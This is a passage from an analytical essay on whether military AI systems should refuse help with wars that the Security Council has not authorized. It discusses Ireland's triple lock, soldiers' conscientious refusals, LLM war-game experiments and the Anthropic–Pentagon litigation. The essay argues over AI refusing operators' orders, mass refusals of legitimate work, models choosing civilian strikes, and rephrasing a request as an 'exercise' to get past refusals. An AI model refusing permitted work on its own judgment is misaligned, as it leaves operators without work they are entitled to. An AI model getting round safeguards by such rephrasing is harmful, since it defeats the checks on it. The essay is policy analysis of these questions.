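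The word "established" became a problem once the Council began to leave missions to regional organisations. The Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Act 2006* (2006) replaced it with "established, mandated, authorised, endorsed, supported, approved or otherwise sanctioned". In the debate, the minister said that a resolution's wording should not keep Irish soldiers out of a UN peace operation (Oireachtas (2006)). An opposition member proposed adding only "authorised", but the minister refused because resolutions that "endorsed" or "supported" a force might still have fallen outside the law (Oireachtas (2006)).

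The Irish test is much looser than the authorization-only rule. If the Council had adopted the Hormuz draft of April 2026, which only encouraged states to protect shipping, Irish lawyers could have argued that the UN had "supported" an escort fleet. This looseness is acceptable because the test is whether the UN approves of a mission, and most of the missions Ireland joins have the host government's consent.

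The UN condition applies to deployments of any size, although newspapers usually say it applies only to those of more than twelve troops. Section 2 of the Oireachtas Act of 1960 excuses unarmed forces and contingents of up to twelve from the Dáil vote but not from the UN condition, so a party of four still needs a resolution.

The law also lists jobs abroad that need only the government's approval, including training, sport, ceremonies, disaster relief and "monitoring, observation or advisory duties". Read literally, that last item would cover military advisers like those Britain, France and Italy sent to the Libyan rebels in 2011. Anyone writing a restraint for an AI would need a similar list, and would find it just as hard to keep short and harmless.

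Irish soldiers may also gather and embark with a UN-backed force before the Dáil votes, as long as they don't deploy until it has. Under a similar rule, an AI could help with planning before an approval arrives.

The triple lock does not apply to the defence of Ireland itself. Under the Irish constitution, the government may take whatever steps it thinks necessary against an actual invasion. The triple lock therefore avoids the worst result of the authorization-only rule, under which Ukraine's AI would have refused to fire on Russian columns. But without a UN resolution, it would stop Irish troops from joining a coalition to defend another country, even though collective self-defence makes that lawful.

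### Whether the General Assembly can unlock it

A General Assembly resolution is enough under the wording of the statute, because both the 1960 and the 2006 definitions name the Assembly, where no state has a veto. Paul Murphy, a left-wing member of the Dáil, has pressed this point against the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, who replied that "essentially, it is the Security Council that has the veto". The Journal's *Does the UN Security Council have final say* found that the statute supports Murphy.

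Martin's case is stronger on practice. The Journal found only one peacekeeping force that the Assembly had created. That was in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed action in the Council over their own attack on Egypt. The Journal missed the small UN force in West New Guinea in 1962, which was also based on an Assembly resolution, but a second example from more than sixty years ago doesn't help Murphy much. Diplomats told The Irish Times that approval through the Assembly was far-fetched.

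The General Assembly can only recommend action, so the UN force sent to Egypt in 1956 needed Egypt's consent to enter, and it left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew that consent. A designer could safely let an AI accept an Assembly resolution as approval for a peacekeeping mission that the host government has consented to, but not as permission to fight a government that objects.

### Two missions that Ireland missed

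In March 2003 the EU launched its first military operation, sending a few hundred soldiers to Macedonia at the Macedonian government's request. Ireland did not take part because its government held that no UN resolution met the statutory test. Nobody had vetoed a resolution on the EU mission. China's veto of February 1999, which opponents of the triple lock often blame for Ireland's absence, ended the UN's own force in Macedonia.

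In resolution 1371 of September 2001, the Council "strongly supports" a multinational security presence in Macedonia, but Irish law in 2003 did not count "supports" as sufficient authorization to send troops. Under the list of accepted verbs adopted in 2006, Ireland could probably have joined the EU mission, though one could object that the Council had meant the NATO force that the mission later replaced. Macedonia therefore shows the effect of a rule that depends on a particular verb better than it shows a veto keeping Ireland out.

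The more recent case is Operation Irini, an EU naval mission that inspected ships off Libya for smuggled weapons. Ireland sent a patrol vessel for 46 days in 2023. The Council resolution authorizing the inspections lapsed on 24 May 2026, and Ireland withdrew its remaining four people, as The Irish Times' *McEntee expresses ‘deep regret’ over non-renewal of EU Mediterranean naval mission* (2026) reports. Helen McEntee, the minister for defence and foreign affairs, later said that 23 other countries had stayed. She told the Dáil that without the triple lock the government's decision "would have differed materially", according to The Irish Times' *Major Dáil row on the cards* (2026).

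Nobody vetoed the renewal of this mandate either. France and Greece, which had sponsored earlier renewals, did not submit another. Ean Libya's *مجلس الأمن يوقف تجديد التفويض الأممي لـ«عملية إيريني» في ليبيا* relays a Greek newspaper's account that diplomats feared a veto by a permanent member. AGC Communication News' *LIBIA. Operazione IRINI* reports both a veto threat against a plan to extend the inspections to smuggled oil and Libyan opposition to renewal. The threat of a veto, Libya's objection or both may have prevented the renewal. Whatever the reason, Ireland had to leave the operation, because its law depends only on whether a resolution exists.

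The Irish Times' *Ireland looks to increase troop numbers in Bosnia and Kosovo* (2026) reports that by October Irini had turned to the "shadow fleet", the ships with fraudulent registrations that carry Russian oil in breach of sanctions. McEntee wants Irish personnel to return to the mission. But the Council had approved it to keep weapons out of Libya, and pursuing Russia's oil tankers is a different task against another opponent. A defender of the triple lock could fairly say that it removed Irish sailors from a mission whose purpose was about to change.

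The law has done little known harm, judging by these two cases, but nobody can count the missions that ministers never proposed because they knew it would forbid them. The harm may also be about to grow. More than 300 Irish soldiers serve with the UN force in southern Lebanon, which starts winding down early in 2027 after the United States withdrew its support. The EU is planning a smaller mission there to train the Lebanese army, but under the present law Ireland couldn't join without a UN mandate. Irish planners are meanwhile considering larger contributions to the missions in Kosovo and Bosnia, which still have mandates.

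### The case for repeal and the case against

The government's main argument is about sovereignty. In *Seanad Statement by the Minister for Defence, Helen McEntee TD*, McEntee told the upper house that Council members could "bind this country's hands" by using or threatening a veto. John O'Brennan, a professor of European politics, asked in The Irish Times why Ireland should need other states' agreement instead of relying on the people its voters elect.

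The supply of mandates has shrunk less than ministers suggest when they say that the Council has approved no new peacekeeping mission since 2014. That is true only of missions the UN runs itself. The Council has since authorized forces run by other states, including one for Haiti in 2023 and the stabilization force for Gaza in 2025, and the 2006 definition covers those as well.

The opposition replies that requiring outside approval keeps Ireland out of other countries' wars. Peadar Tóibín, leader of the small party Aontú, worries that a force in Lebanon could end up fighting Hezbollah. Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, argues that only a referendum should remove the triple lock, because many people voted for the Nice and Lisbon treaties at the second attempt after the government promised to keep it (The Irish Times' *Opposition TDs call for referendum on proposed scrapping of triple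 lock* (2026)). Martin himself once called the rule "central to our neutrality". In a September 2026 opinion poll, 44% favoured keeping it, 34% favoured removing it and 22% were unsure.

O'Brennan's objection would apply to an AI restraint too, but it misses the reason for having one, which is to stop a government from acting on its own bad judgment. The government has a stronger case against using the Council as the outside body that does this, since Irish voters never chose Russia or the United States for that role.

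### What the bill would change

The government presented the Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026* (2026) on 16 June. The bill keeps the list of seven verbs but would widen who may establish, endorse or support a mission to any "international organisation", including the EU and any regional body that acts consistently with the UN Charter. The mission must be for peacekeeping, peace enforcement or conflict prevention, "consistent with the principles of the Charter". The Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) states that "the requirement for a UN mandate will be removed".

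| | Law in force | Bill as presented | With the amendments announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the international force | The Council or the General Assembly | The UN, the EU or another qualifying organisation | As in the bill, but peace enforcement needs a Council mandate |
| Role of UN resolutions in other missions | Essential | None | The government must "have regard" to them |
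| Largest armed contingent without a Dáil vote | 12 | 50 | No change announced |

Under the bill as presented, the government would decide whether a mission fits the Charter's principles, and the minister would review that judgment in an annual report to the Dáil. If this had been the law in March 1999, an Irish government that accepted Belgium's argument for bombing Yugoslavia could have asked the Dáil to send a contingent to help NATO. A parliamentary committee had seen this weakness in July 2025 and recommended a safeguard that the bill leaves out. According to The Irish Times' *Reform of ‘triple lock’ for overseas military missions to begin in autumn* (2025), the committee recommended that an independent body conduct a legal review of every proposed deployment and repeat it at intervals while the troops were abroad.

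The Dáil passed the bill's second stage, the vote on its general principles, by 79 votes to 71 on 21 October 2026. In November, Willie O'Dea, a former defence minister from Martin's party, Fianna Fáil, tabled an amendment with the support of nine colleagues. It would require a minister to name a current General Assembly resolution and explain how the deployment was "wholly consistent with the aims and purposes" of that resolution. The Assembly would not have to approve the mission itself (The Irish Times' *Willie O’Dea seeking extra conditions in legislation scrapping triple lock* (2026)).

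O'Dea's condition would have done little to restrain a determined government. He himself has said that the UN is certain to have resolutions on any trouble in the world. Most of them favour peace, security and the protection of civilians, which nearly every government that sends troops also claims to favour. An AI told to find a resolution whose aims matched its orders would nearly always succeed. McEntee rejected the idea anyway, because she didn't want to replace the Council's block "with another potential block" (The Irish Times' *Triple lock Bill won’t change in a way that ‘ties our hands’* (2026)).

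At the start of December the government moved to end the committee's line-by-line debate. Most of the opposition walked out of parliament in protest on 1 December, and the committee finished the next day after more than sixteen hours. It never reached 59 of the amendments, according to Reilly's *The 59 amendments never debated*.

McEntee also announced her own amendments. The most important would state that Irish troops need a Security Council mandate for peace enforcement, meaning missions that include an element of force. She says this was already implied, presumably because the bill requires respect for the Charter. Another would require the government to "have regard" to any Council or Assembly resolution before it sends peacekeepers, but not to follow it (Head Topics' *Willie O'Dea Backs Government Plan to Overhaul Ireland's Triple Lock*). On 3 December O'Dea said he was satisfied, and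 McNally (2026) reported in *12 Fianna Fáil TDs to back triple lock bill* that O'Dea and his allies would vote for the bill.

Members of the same party already disagree about what they won. Pat the Cope Gallagher, one of the rebels, told his local station that the government had backed down, and Highland Radio's *Government backs down on plans to scrap Triple Lock, says Donegal TD* (2026) reported that missions would still need approval from the Council or the Assembly. If the other accounts of the amendments are accurate, only peace enforcement missions would need approval, and only the Council could give it. A minister can meet a duty to "have regard" to a resolution by reading it and disagreeing.

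By 4 December the Dáil had not voted on the amended bill. The government expected to bring it back the following week and wanted it passed before Christmas. Some campaigners hope that President Catherine Connolly, who defended the triple lock when she sat in the Dáil, will then refer it to the Supreme Court.

If the amendments pass, Irish law will come closer to the authorization-only rule, which also applies only to the use of force. Ireland would need the Council's permission to fight abroad but could approve other deployments itself. Disputes would then be about how to classify a mission. McEntee has suggested that the EU's mission in Lebanon might involve "force protection" rather than peace enforcement, in which case it would need no mandate. The government would choose the classification before the soldiers left, but soldiers protecting themselves against Hezbollah may end up in much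 the same fighting under either one.

### The major who would not work on the software

In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff was helping develop software that the German armed forces would use to manage supplies, personnel and money. Germany had opposed the invasion of Iraq, but it let American forces use its airspace and their bases in Germany, and German soldiers guarded some of those bases. Pfaff asked whether his superiors could rule out that his work would support the war. They couldn't, so he refused to continue. The army sent him for a psychiatric examination, and in 2004 a military disciplinary court demoted him to captain.

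The Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff on 21 June 2005. It reasoned that German soldiers owe conscientious rather than unconditional obedience, and that the constitution protects a soldier's freedom of conscience even if he isn't a pacifist and wants to stay in the army. The judges found that Pfaff had made a serious moral decision that he felt bound to follow. In their view, the army should have offered him other work.

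The court also examined the law on the war at length. It found grave legal objections to the invasion, because the Council's resolutions did not authorize it and Iraq had not attacked anybody, and it extended those objections to Germany's help. But the court acquitted Pfaff because of his conscience, and the acquittal did not depend on finding the war illegal. The legal objections helped explain why an officer might reasonably have found himself in a moral conflict.

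Pfaff's case is unusually close to that of an AI working in logistics. The software would not have affected the war in Iraq for years, if ever, and it could equally have served a flood relief operation. Given that uncertainty, Pfaff would stop work unless his superiors could rule out a link to the war. An AI that followed this standard would refuse a lot of harmless work, since hardly anyone can promise that a spare part will never reach a war zone.

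### The doctor and the date of his orders

Flight Lieutenant Malcolm Kendall-Smith, a doctor in Britain's Royal Air Force, had served two tours in the Gulf region when he received orders to prepare for Basra, in southern Iraq, in the summer of 2005. By then he had studied the legal arguments and decided the invasion had been illegal. He refused the deployment and the training for it.

His lawyers argued that an order to join an illegal war is not a lawful order. In March 2006 Jack Bayliss, the judge advocate who decided questions of law at the court martial, ruled that the legality of the invasion was irrelevant because the orders dated from 2005. By then the Council had authorized a multinational force in Iraq to use "all necessary measures", and had reaffirmed that authorization in resolution 1546 of June 2004, at the request of Iraq's new government. British troops were therefore in Basra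 lawfully, whether or not the invasion had been legal. Bayliss also held that only people who shape a state's policy can commit the crime of aggression, which excludes a flight lieutenant.

A panel of officers convicted Kendall-Smith in April on all five charges. He received eight months in prison and dismissal from the service, and had to pay £20,000 towards the costs. When sentencing him, Bayliss said that people in uniform could not pick and choose which orders to obey.

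The two courts considered different years and applied different law, so the cases are not opposite answers to one question, as people sometimes suggest. The German judges protected a soldier's sincere objection of conscience in a case about April 2003, when no resolution clearly authorized the war. The British judge asked only whether the orders were lawful in June and July 2005, when a resolution clearly authorized the force in Iraq. An AI that followed the authorization-only rule and was told to decline when in doubt would have agreed with both results, because it would have refused to help with the invasion but agreed to schedule Kendall-Smith's flight to Basra.

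That consistency will not satisfy people who share Kendall-Smith's complaint that a government had started an illegal war and then obtained a mandate to manage the consequences. Bayliss's answer doesn't deny this. A person can object to the occupation because of the invasion, but an AI that relies on current resolutions cannot.

### One refusal, or all of them

After Kendall-Smith refused, the air force needed another doctor, while the software project went on without Pfaff. Courts can be generous to a man like Pfaff because his refusal does the state so little harm. The judges would have faced a very different case if every officer in the German army had stopped work at once.

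An armed force may run thousands of copies of one AI system with the same weights and instructions, so if one copy refuses to act because it judges a resolution insufficient, the others will tend to refuse too. If that judgment is right, the refusal restrains the force far more than human conscience did in 2003, when hardly any British officers refused and the invasion of Iraq went ahead on schedule. If it is wrong, no dissenting copy carries on with the work. For example, if the systems supplying a peacekeeping force all judged resolution 2803 defective because it omits Chapter VII, food deliveries and medical flights could stop along with the raids.

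The German court's remedy suggests one way to limit the damage. Pfaff was entitled to other duties, and an AI could likewise decline a particular task and continue with the others. If a mandate were doubtful, it could stop helping with targeting but keep supporting the field hospital. Irini suggests giving advance warning. McEntee had told the Dáil earlier in May that the Irish personnel would have to leave if the mandate ended. An AI that tracks expiry dates could give its operators several weeks' notice, so they could arrange for people to take over or ask the Council for a renewal.

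Soldiers who refuse orders also risk punishment, which helps others judge their refusal. Pfaff risked his career and Kendall-Smith went to prison, so nobody could easily accuse either of them of wanting an easier posting. An AI loses nothing by refusing. A thousand identical refusals from one model are also only one opinion, whereas if a thousand officers had each read the resolutions and refused at the risk of a court martial, that would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the war.

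The triple lock differs from both because it doesn't leave the decision to the people who carry out the mission. The four Irish personnel on Irini didn't have to interpret a resolution, because ministers decided that the mandate had ended and brought them home. Ministers make this check once for each mission, with lawyers and usually some time to think, while an AI might have to make it for every request.

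Changing the Irish rule has also required a published bill, a close vote and months of argument, and even the government's attempt to shorten the debate was front-page news. A defence ministry could remove a restraint from its AI with a software update on a closed network, and parliament might not learn of it until after a war had started. A legislature that wanted the restraint to last could write it into the law on deployments, so that ministers would have to ask the legislature before removing it.

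## Whether AI models could apply the test and governments would accept it

If a state wanted software to apply a rule like Ireland's, the AI model would have to read the resolution correctly and keep to its reading when a user objected. The armed forces would also have to accept a tool that might refuse. Experiments on language models give some evidence about whether a model could apply the rule, though less than they first seem to. The best evidence so far on whether armed forces would accept such a tool is a legal dispute between the US military and the AI company Anthropic.

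### What the experiments measured

The experiment described earlier, from *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025), used prompts based on the 161 rules of customary humanitarian law catalogued by the Red Cross. Most models refused most of the prompts, and when the researchers added a standard safety instruction, most also explained their refusals better. But requests in technical language or for computer code exposed weaknesses, and military staff make technical requests routinely. Mavi and colleagues also cite research in which models answered harmful questions rephrased in the past tense. That rephrasing would hardly suit a request to plan an invasion, but a staff officer could easily describe the invasion as an exercise.

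In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act for states in a simulated crisis and recorded which targets they chose. He ran 90 simulations of many turns each, set in three regions of the world, and didn't ask the models for war crimes. All three still attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

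These are old models, and Drinkall does not claim that they predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. The two experiments also differ too much to compare their percentages directly. Still, they suggest that a model may refuse a war crime when the user names it and then choose one itself while pursuing a goal. An AI that depended on Council resolutions would face the same difficulty, because an officer asking for a fuel schedule won't mention that the Council has not authorized the use of force.

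Both experiments concern conduct in war and not the decision to start one.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) uses Security Council records to test models on tasks such as predicting whether the Council will adopt a draft resolution. That skill is useful to a diplomat, but an AI applying the authorization-only rule needs to know what the Council has already done.

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on General Assembly resolutions, including 5,555 on which governments disagreed. The model receives the text of a resolution and must answer yes, no or abstain in a single word, judging only the content and not assuming that it represents any country. This measures whether a model supports a resolution, which matters here because a model that opposes a resolution might also read it narrowly.

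The paper warns that a different language or an assigned role could change the answers. A military system would have an assigned role, since its operator would tell it whose army it serves. The Council publishes its resolutions in six official languages, so French and American officers in one coalition might get different answers about the same mandate.

A better test of the authorization-only rule would give a model several real texts, such as resolutions 678, 1441 and 2803 and the failed Hormuz draft, along with copies that had a date or a verb changed. The model would then receive requests for help with particular operations, and half the requests would include a memo from a government lawyer stating that the Council had authorized the force. The experimenters could count how often the model misread the text, and how often it read the text correctly but deferred to the memo. The second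 count matters more, because a government that wants help with a legally doubtful war is likely to supply such a memo.

Today's models could probably handle the text-matching steps in the reading procedure above. The steps that need legal judgment are harder to score, because a text like resolution 1441 has no agreed correct reading. An experimenter could check only whether the model gave the same answer each time and declined doubtful cases as instructed.

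### "All lawful uses"

In 2024, the American military began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in connection with its operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, has used special versions named Claude Gov since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

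Anthropic's contract terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations, among other things. They prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person's decision. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services.

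Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Neither exclusion concerns whether a war is lawful. Claude could respect both and still help plan the invasion of any country, provided that a person approved each strike. Amodei did not want to prevent this. He wrote on 26 February that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The dispute was therefore about a much narrower restriction than a requirement of Security Council authorization.

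Anthropic's constitution, the document of principles it uses to train Claude, comes closer to the subject. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize or concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

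Those questions are more useful for judging a coup than an invasion, because an elected government with independent courts can still attack its neighbour openly. The constitution does not make Claude's help with force depend on the Security Council. Anthropic says the constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Claude Gov is a specialised product, so the constitution may not fully apply to it.

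### What the court record says about Venezuela

Press reports linked Claude to the American seizure of President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, but the court documents establish much less. The opening summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., mentions only a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation". According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, Anthropic itself entered into the record media reports identifying the operation as Maduro's capture.

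The dispute began with a remark to a software supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology while talking to the supplier. The California district court found nothing in the record showing whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

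The record does not show what, if anything, Claude did in the operation. But if the media reports named the right operation, Anthropic had no objection to the use of its model in an operation that the authorization-only rule would have barred.

### Two statutes and two answers

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods, to get Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is indispensable to it.

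Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally excluded the company under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each exclusion in a different court.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao; Karen Henderson dissented |
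| Statute | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld |

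Judge Lin found very little support for the designation. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had backed away from the memo's claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a war. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the department, the company cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. Lin also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation, which suggests he did not see the company as a saboteur. She accepted that the department could buy its AI from any company it liked, but held that it could not use a security law to punish a critic.

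Judge Katsas started from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. He considered this training a form of manipulation under the statute, whose definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges accepted that the company meant well. They had "no quarrel" with the California decision, because Section 3252 requires an adversary, a word that implies hostility.

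Judge Henderson thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her point applies to every major AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If all such training counts as manipulation, a supplier's main protection is the requirement that the secretary find a security risk.

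The two courts also described the restrictions differently. Lin called the limits on military use purely contractual and found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. Katsas wrote that the company encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

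The accounts are easier to reconcile if one separates the model the department already has from the next one it receives. Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered, but it could train a new one to refuse. The government told the California court that it feared this kind of change before delivery.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words indicated which threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably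 agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A refusal that depends on the Council

If the D.C. ruling stands, a company that trained its model to require a Council resolution would be even easier for the department to exclude than Anthropic was. Anthropic could leave its limits in a contract, but a contract clause about Council authorization would depend on the honesty of the government it was supposed to restrain, because a supplier that can't see what happens on a classified network can't know which war its model is helping with. The company would have to build the condition into the model, which is the conduct Katsas called manipulation. The model would also refuse to help with a whole operation, while Anthropic objected to only two kinds of use.

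The company could not protect itself from exclusion by publishing the rule or by pointing out that the rule came from a treaty the United States had ratified. Even after the ruling, though, the secretary must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The California ruling might protect such a company from a government-wide ban imposed for its opinions, but it would not require the department to buy the company's product. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the department cut ties with Anthropic.

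Michael complained about a proposal under which the department would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. A government that objects to calling a company is unlikely to wait for a Security Council vote that China or Russia can veto. It might tolerate the condemnation rule, but only because that rule would not restrain it.

### Predictable for whom

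The military's objection would apply to any supplier, not only Anthropic, because a surprise refusal can kill people if a commander has built a plan around the software. Katsas gave the example of a "critical defense system" that might "fail to engage". The America First Policy Institute, which backed the department, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". The objection also has a democratic basis, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

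If an AI's assistance depended on Council authorization, its decisions could be fairly predictable in clear cases. A NATO planner in March 1999 could have read the three resolutions on Kosovo, seen that none authorized force, and known that an AI under the authorization-only rule would decline. That is easier than guessing how a model will balance helpfulness against harm. But that advantage disappears when a resolution is ambiguous. In 2003, a planner preparing for war in Iraq would have had to guess how the model would interpret resolution 1441, and a replacement model installed in February might have interpreted it differently.

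The objection is strongest for urgent tasks such as missile defence. A refusal during planning, weeks before an attack, gives the staff time to do the work themselves or to ask the Council for a clearer mandate. But the extra time also makes the refusal easier to evade, because the staff can switch to another supplier's model. The Pentagon already wants help with planning. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American project to draft operations plans and orders with language models under human supervision.

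Critics of "all lawful uses" can answer that the phrase doesn't limit governments in practice, because a soldier who asks whether a use is lawful will get the answer from his own government's lawyers. Those lawyers may be honest and still reach the conclusion their ministers need, as Goldsmith did in the ten days before he told Parliament that the invasion of Iraq was legal. The State Department's legal adviser called the 2026 strikes on Iran lawful, although most scholars disagreed.

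The clause also leaves open which law applies. In 1989 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president could order arrests on foreign soil even if they violated Article 2(4) of the Charter, because in its view the article did not bind him under American law. By that reasoning, a raid like the one in Caracas could breach the Charter and still be a "lawful use" under an American contract.

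A defender of the clause can fairly reply that it is a purchasing term, and that Congress, the courts and the voters are supposed to keep a president from starting illegal wars. American courts are cautious about that job. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it said it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The judges took into account that the conflict, presumably the war with Iran, was under way, but they were not asked to decide whether it was lawful.

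So "all lawful uses" leaves the AI relying on the deploying government's word, which is the problem a Council test is meant to solve. The commanders are right, however, that a supplier should not impose a restraint they have not planned for.

Much of this conflict would disappear if the government ordered the restraint. Katsas was concerned that a supplier might stop Claude from doing what the department considered authorized and necessary. If the department had specified that its planning software must decline to assist without a Council mandate, a refusal would mean the software was working as specified. Commanders could test for refusals in advance and plan around them. Ireland adopted a rule of this kind for itself, known as the triple lock.

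An American president is very unlikely to ask for software that refuses to assist in wars without Council approval, and would probably fight Congress if it required the armed forces to use it. Adopting it would be a much smaller change for a government that already needs a UN mandate before it sends troops abroad. That government could write the condition into its next contract for planning software and have its own engineers test the software on old resolutions before any soldier relied on it. It would still need a willing supplier, and the Anthropic case gives American companies a reason to hesitate. A company that trained one customer's model to refuse such wars would show the Pentagon that it could do the same to the next model it delivers there.

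## The argument for the Council, premise by premise, and the alternatives

A government that ordered such software would have to explain to its own generals why a vote by fifteen diplomats in New York should decide what the software does. The best explanation has four premises, put together here for analysis like the three rules:

1. The restraint needs a judge other than the deploying government.
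2. The Council has the legal authority to judge, and its decisions are public and dated.
3. Its decisions match the law on resort to force well enough to rely on.
4. Its mistakes cost less than those of other possible judges.

### A judge outside the government

An outside judge can be useful even when governments don't lie about the law. During the Iran war of 2026, some governments openly doubted the war's legality or played down the law, and backed the war anyway. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) collects examples. Belgium's foreign minister said that the way the United States and Israel had acted did not comply with international norms, but he called their operation "justified for global security". His Dutch counterpart said that international law "isn't the only framework" for judging it. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said this was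 "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". None of these governments had started the war, so they had less reason than the United States or Israel to stretch the law, but they still gave it less weight than the war's goal.

The Charter also counts against letting governments decide alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that a state using force in self-defence carries the burden of justifying it to the Council. It would be strange to let the same state decide whether it has met that burden.

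The strongest objection is that some governments judge themselves fairly well. Britain at first refused to let American forces attack Iran from British bases, and its prime minister said it would "not join offensive action now". Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* infers that the British government thought the American and Israeli attack unlawful, though ministers avoided saying so. No outside judge made Britain refuse. But Britain had also persuaded itself to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An AI that took the British government's word would have made the same choice as ministers both times, so its restraint would have added nothing.

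The premise doesn't require the judge to be an institution. An AI could apply the law itself, and it would then be independent of ministers, but not of the company that trained it or the officers who give it the facts.

### Legal authority and a public record

Under Article 24 of the Charter, UN members gave the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and under Article 25 they agreed to carry out its decisions. No company or panel of professors has a similar mandate. The Council's authorization also makes force lawful that would otherwise have been unlawful, while a legal opinion only describes the existing law.

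It isn't always clear, though, which parts of a resolution are decisions. The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that a resolution can bind members without Chapter VII if the Council meant to create an obligation, and Safia Southey relies on that opinion in *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the verb "demands" creates an obligation. In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, and the US State Department called the resolution non-binding. Two years later the United States voted for resolution 2817, in which the Council used the same verb against Iran.

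This dispute matters to an AI following the authorization-or-self-defence rule, because only a binding order to stop suspends the right of self-defence, but not to one following the condemnation rule, under which any demand counts, binding or not.

The more serious objection is that authority to keep the peace doesn't make the Council a fair judge. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) notes that Iran had claimed self-defense under Article 51 in a letter to the Secretary-General. The Council implicitly rejected that claim when it called Iran's attacks a breach of international law, but it did not examine the strikes that Iran was answering. The United States, which was fighting Iran, chaired the meeting and voted. The Council may well have been right about the attacks on Bahrain's apartment blocks, but it gave no reasoning that an AI could check.

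The Council's decisions are at least easy to date if the AI checks the original text. Verfassungsblog dates resolution 2817 to 12 March, but Del Valle, in *UN Security Council condemns Iran strikes on neighbouring Gulf countries*, reports that the Council voted on Wednesday, which was 11 March.

### Running the rules on the cases

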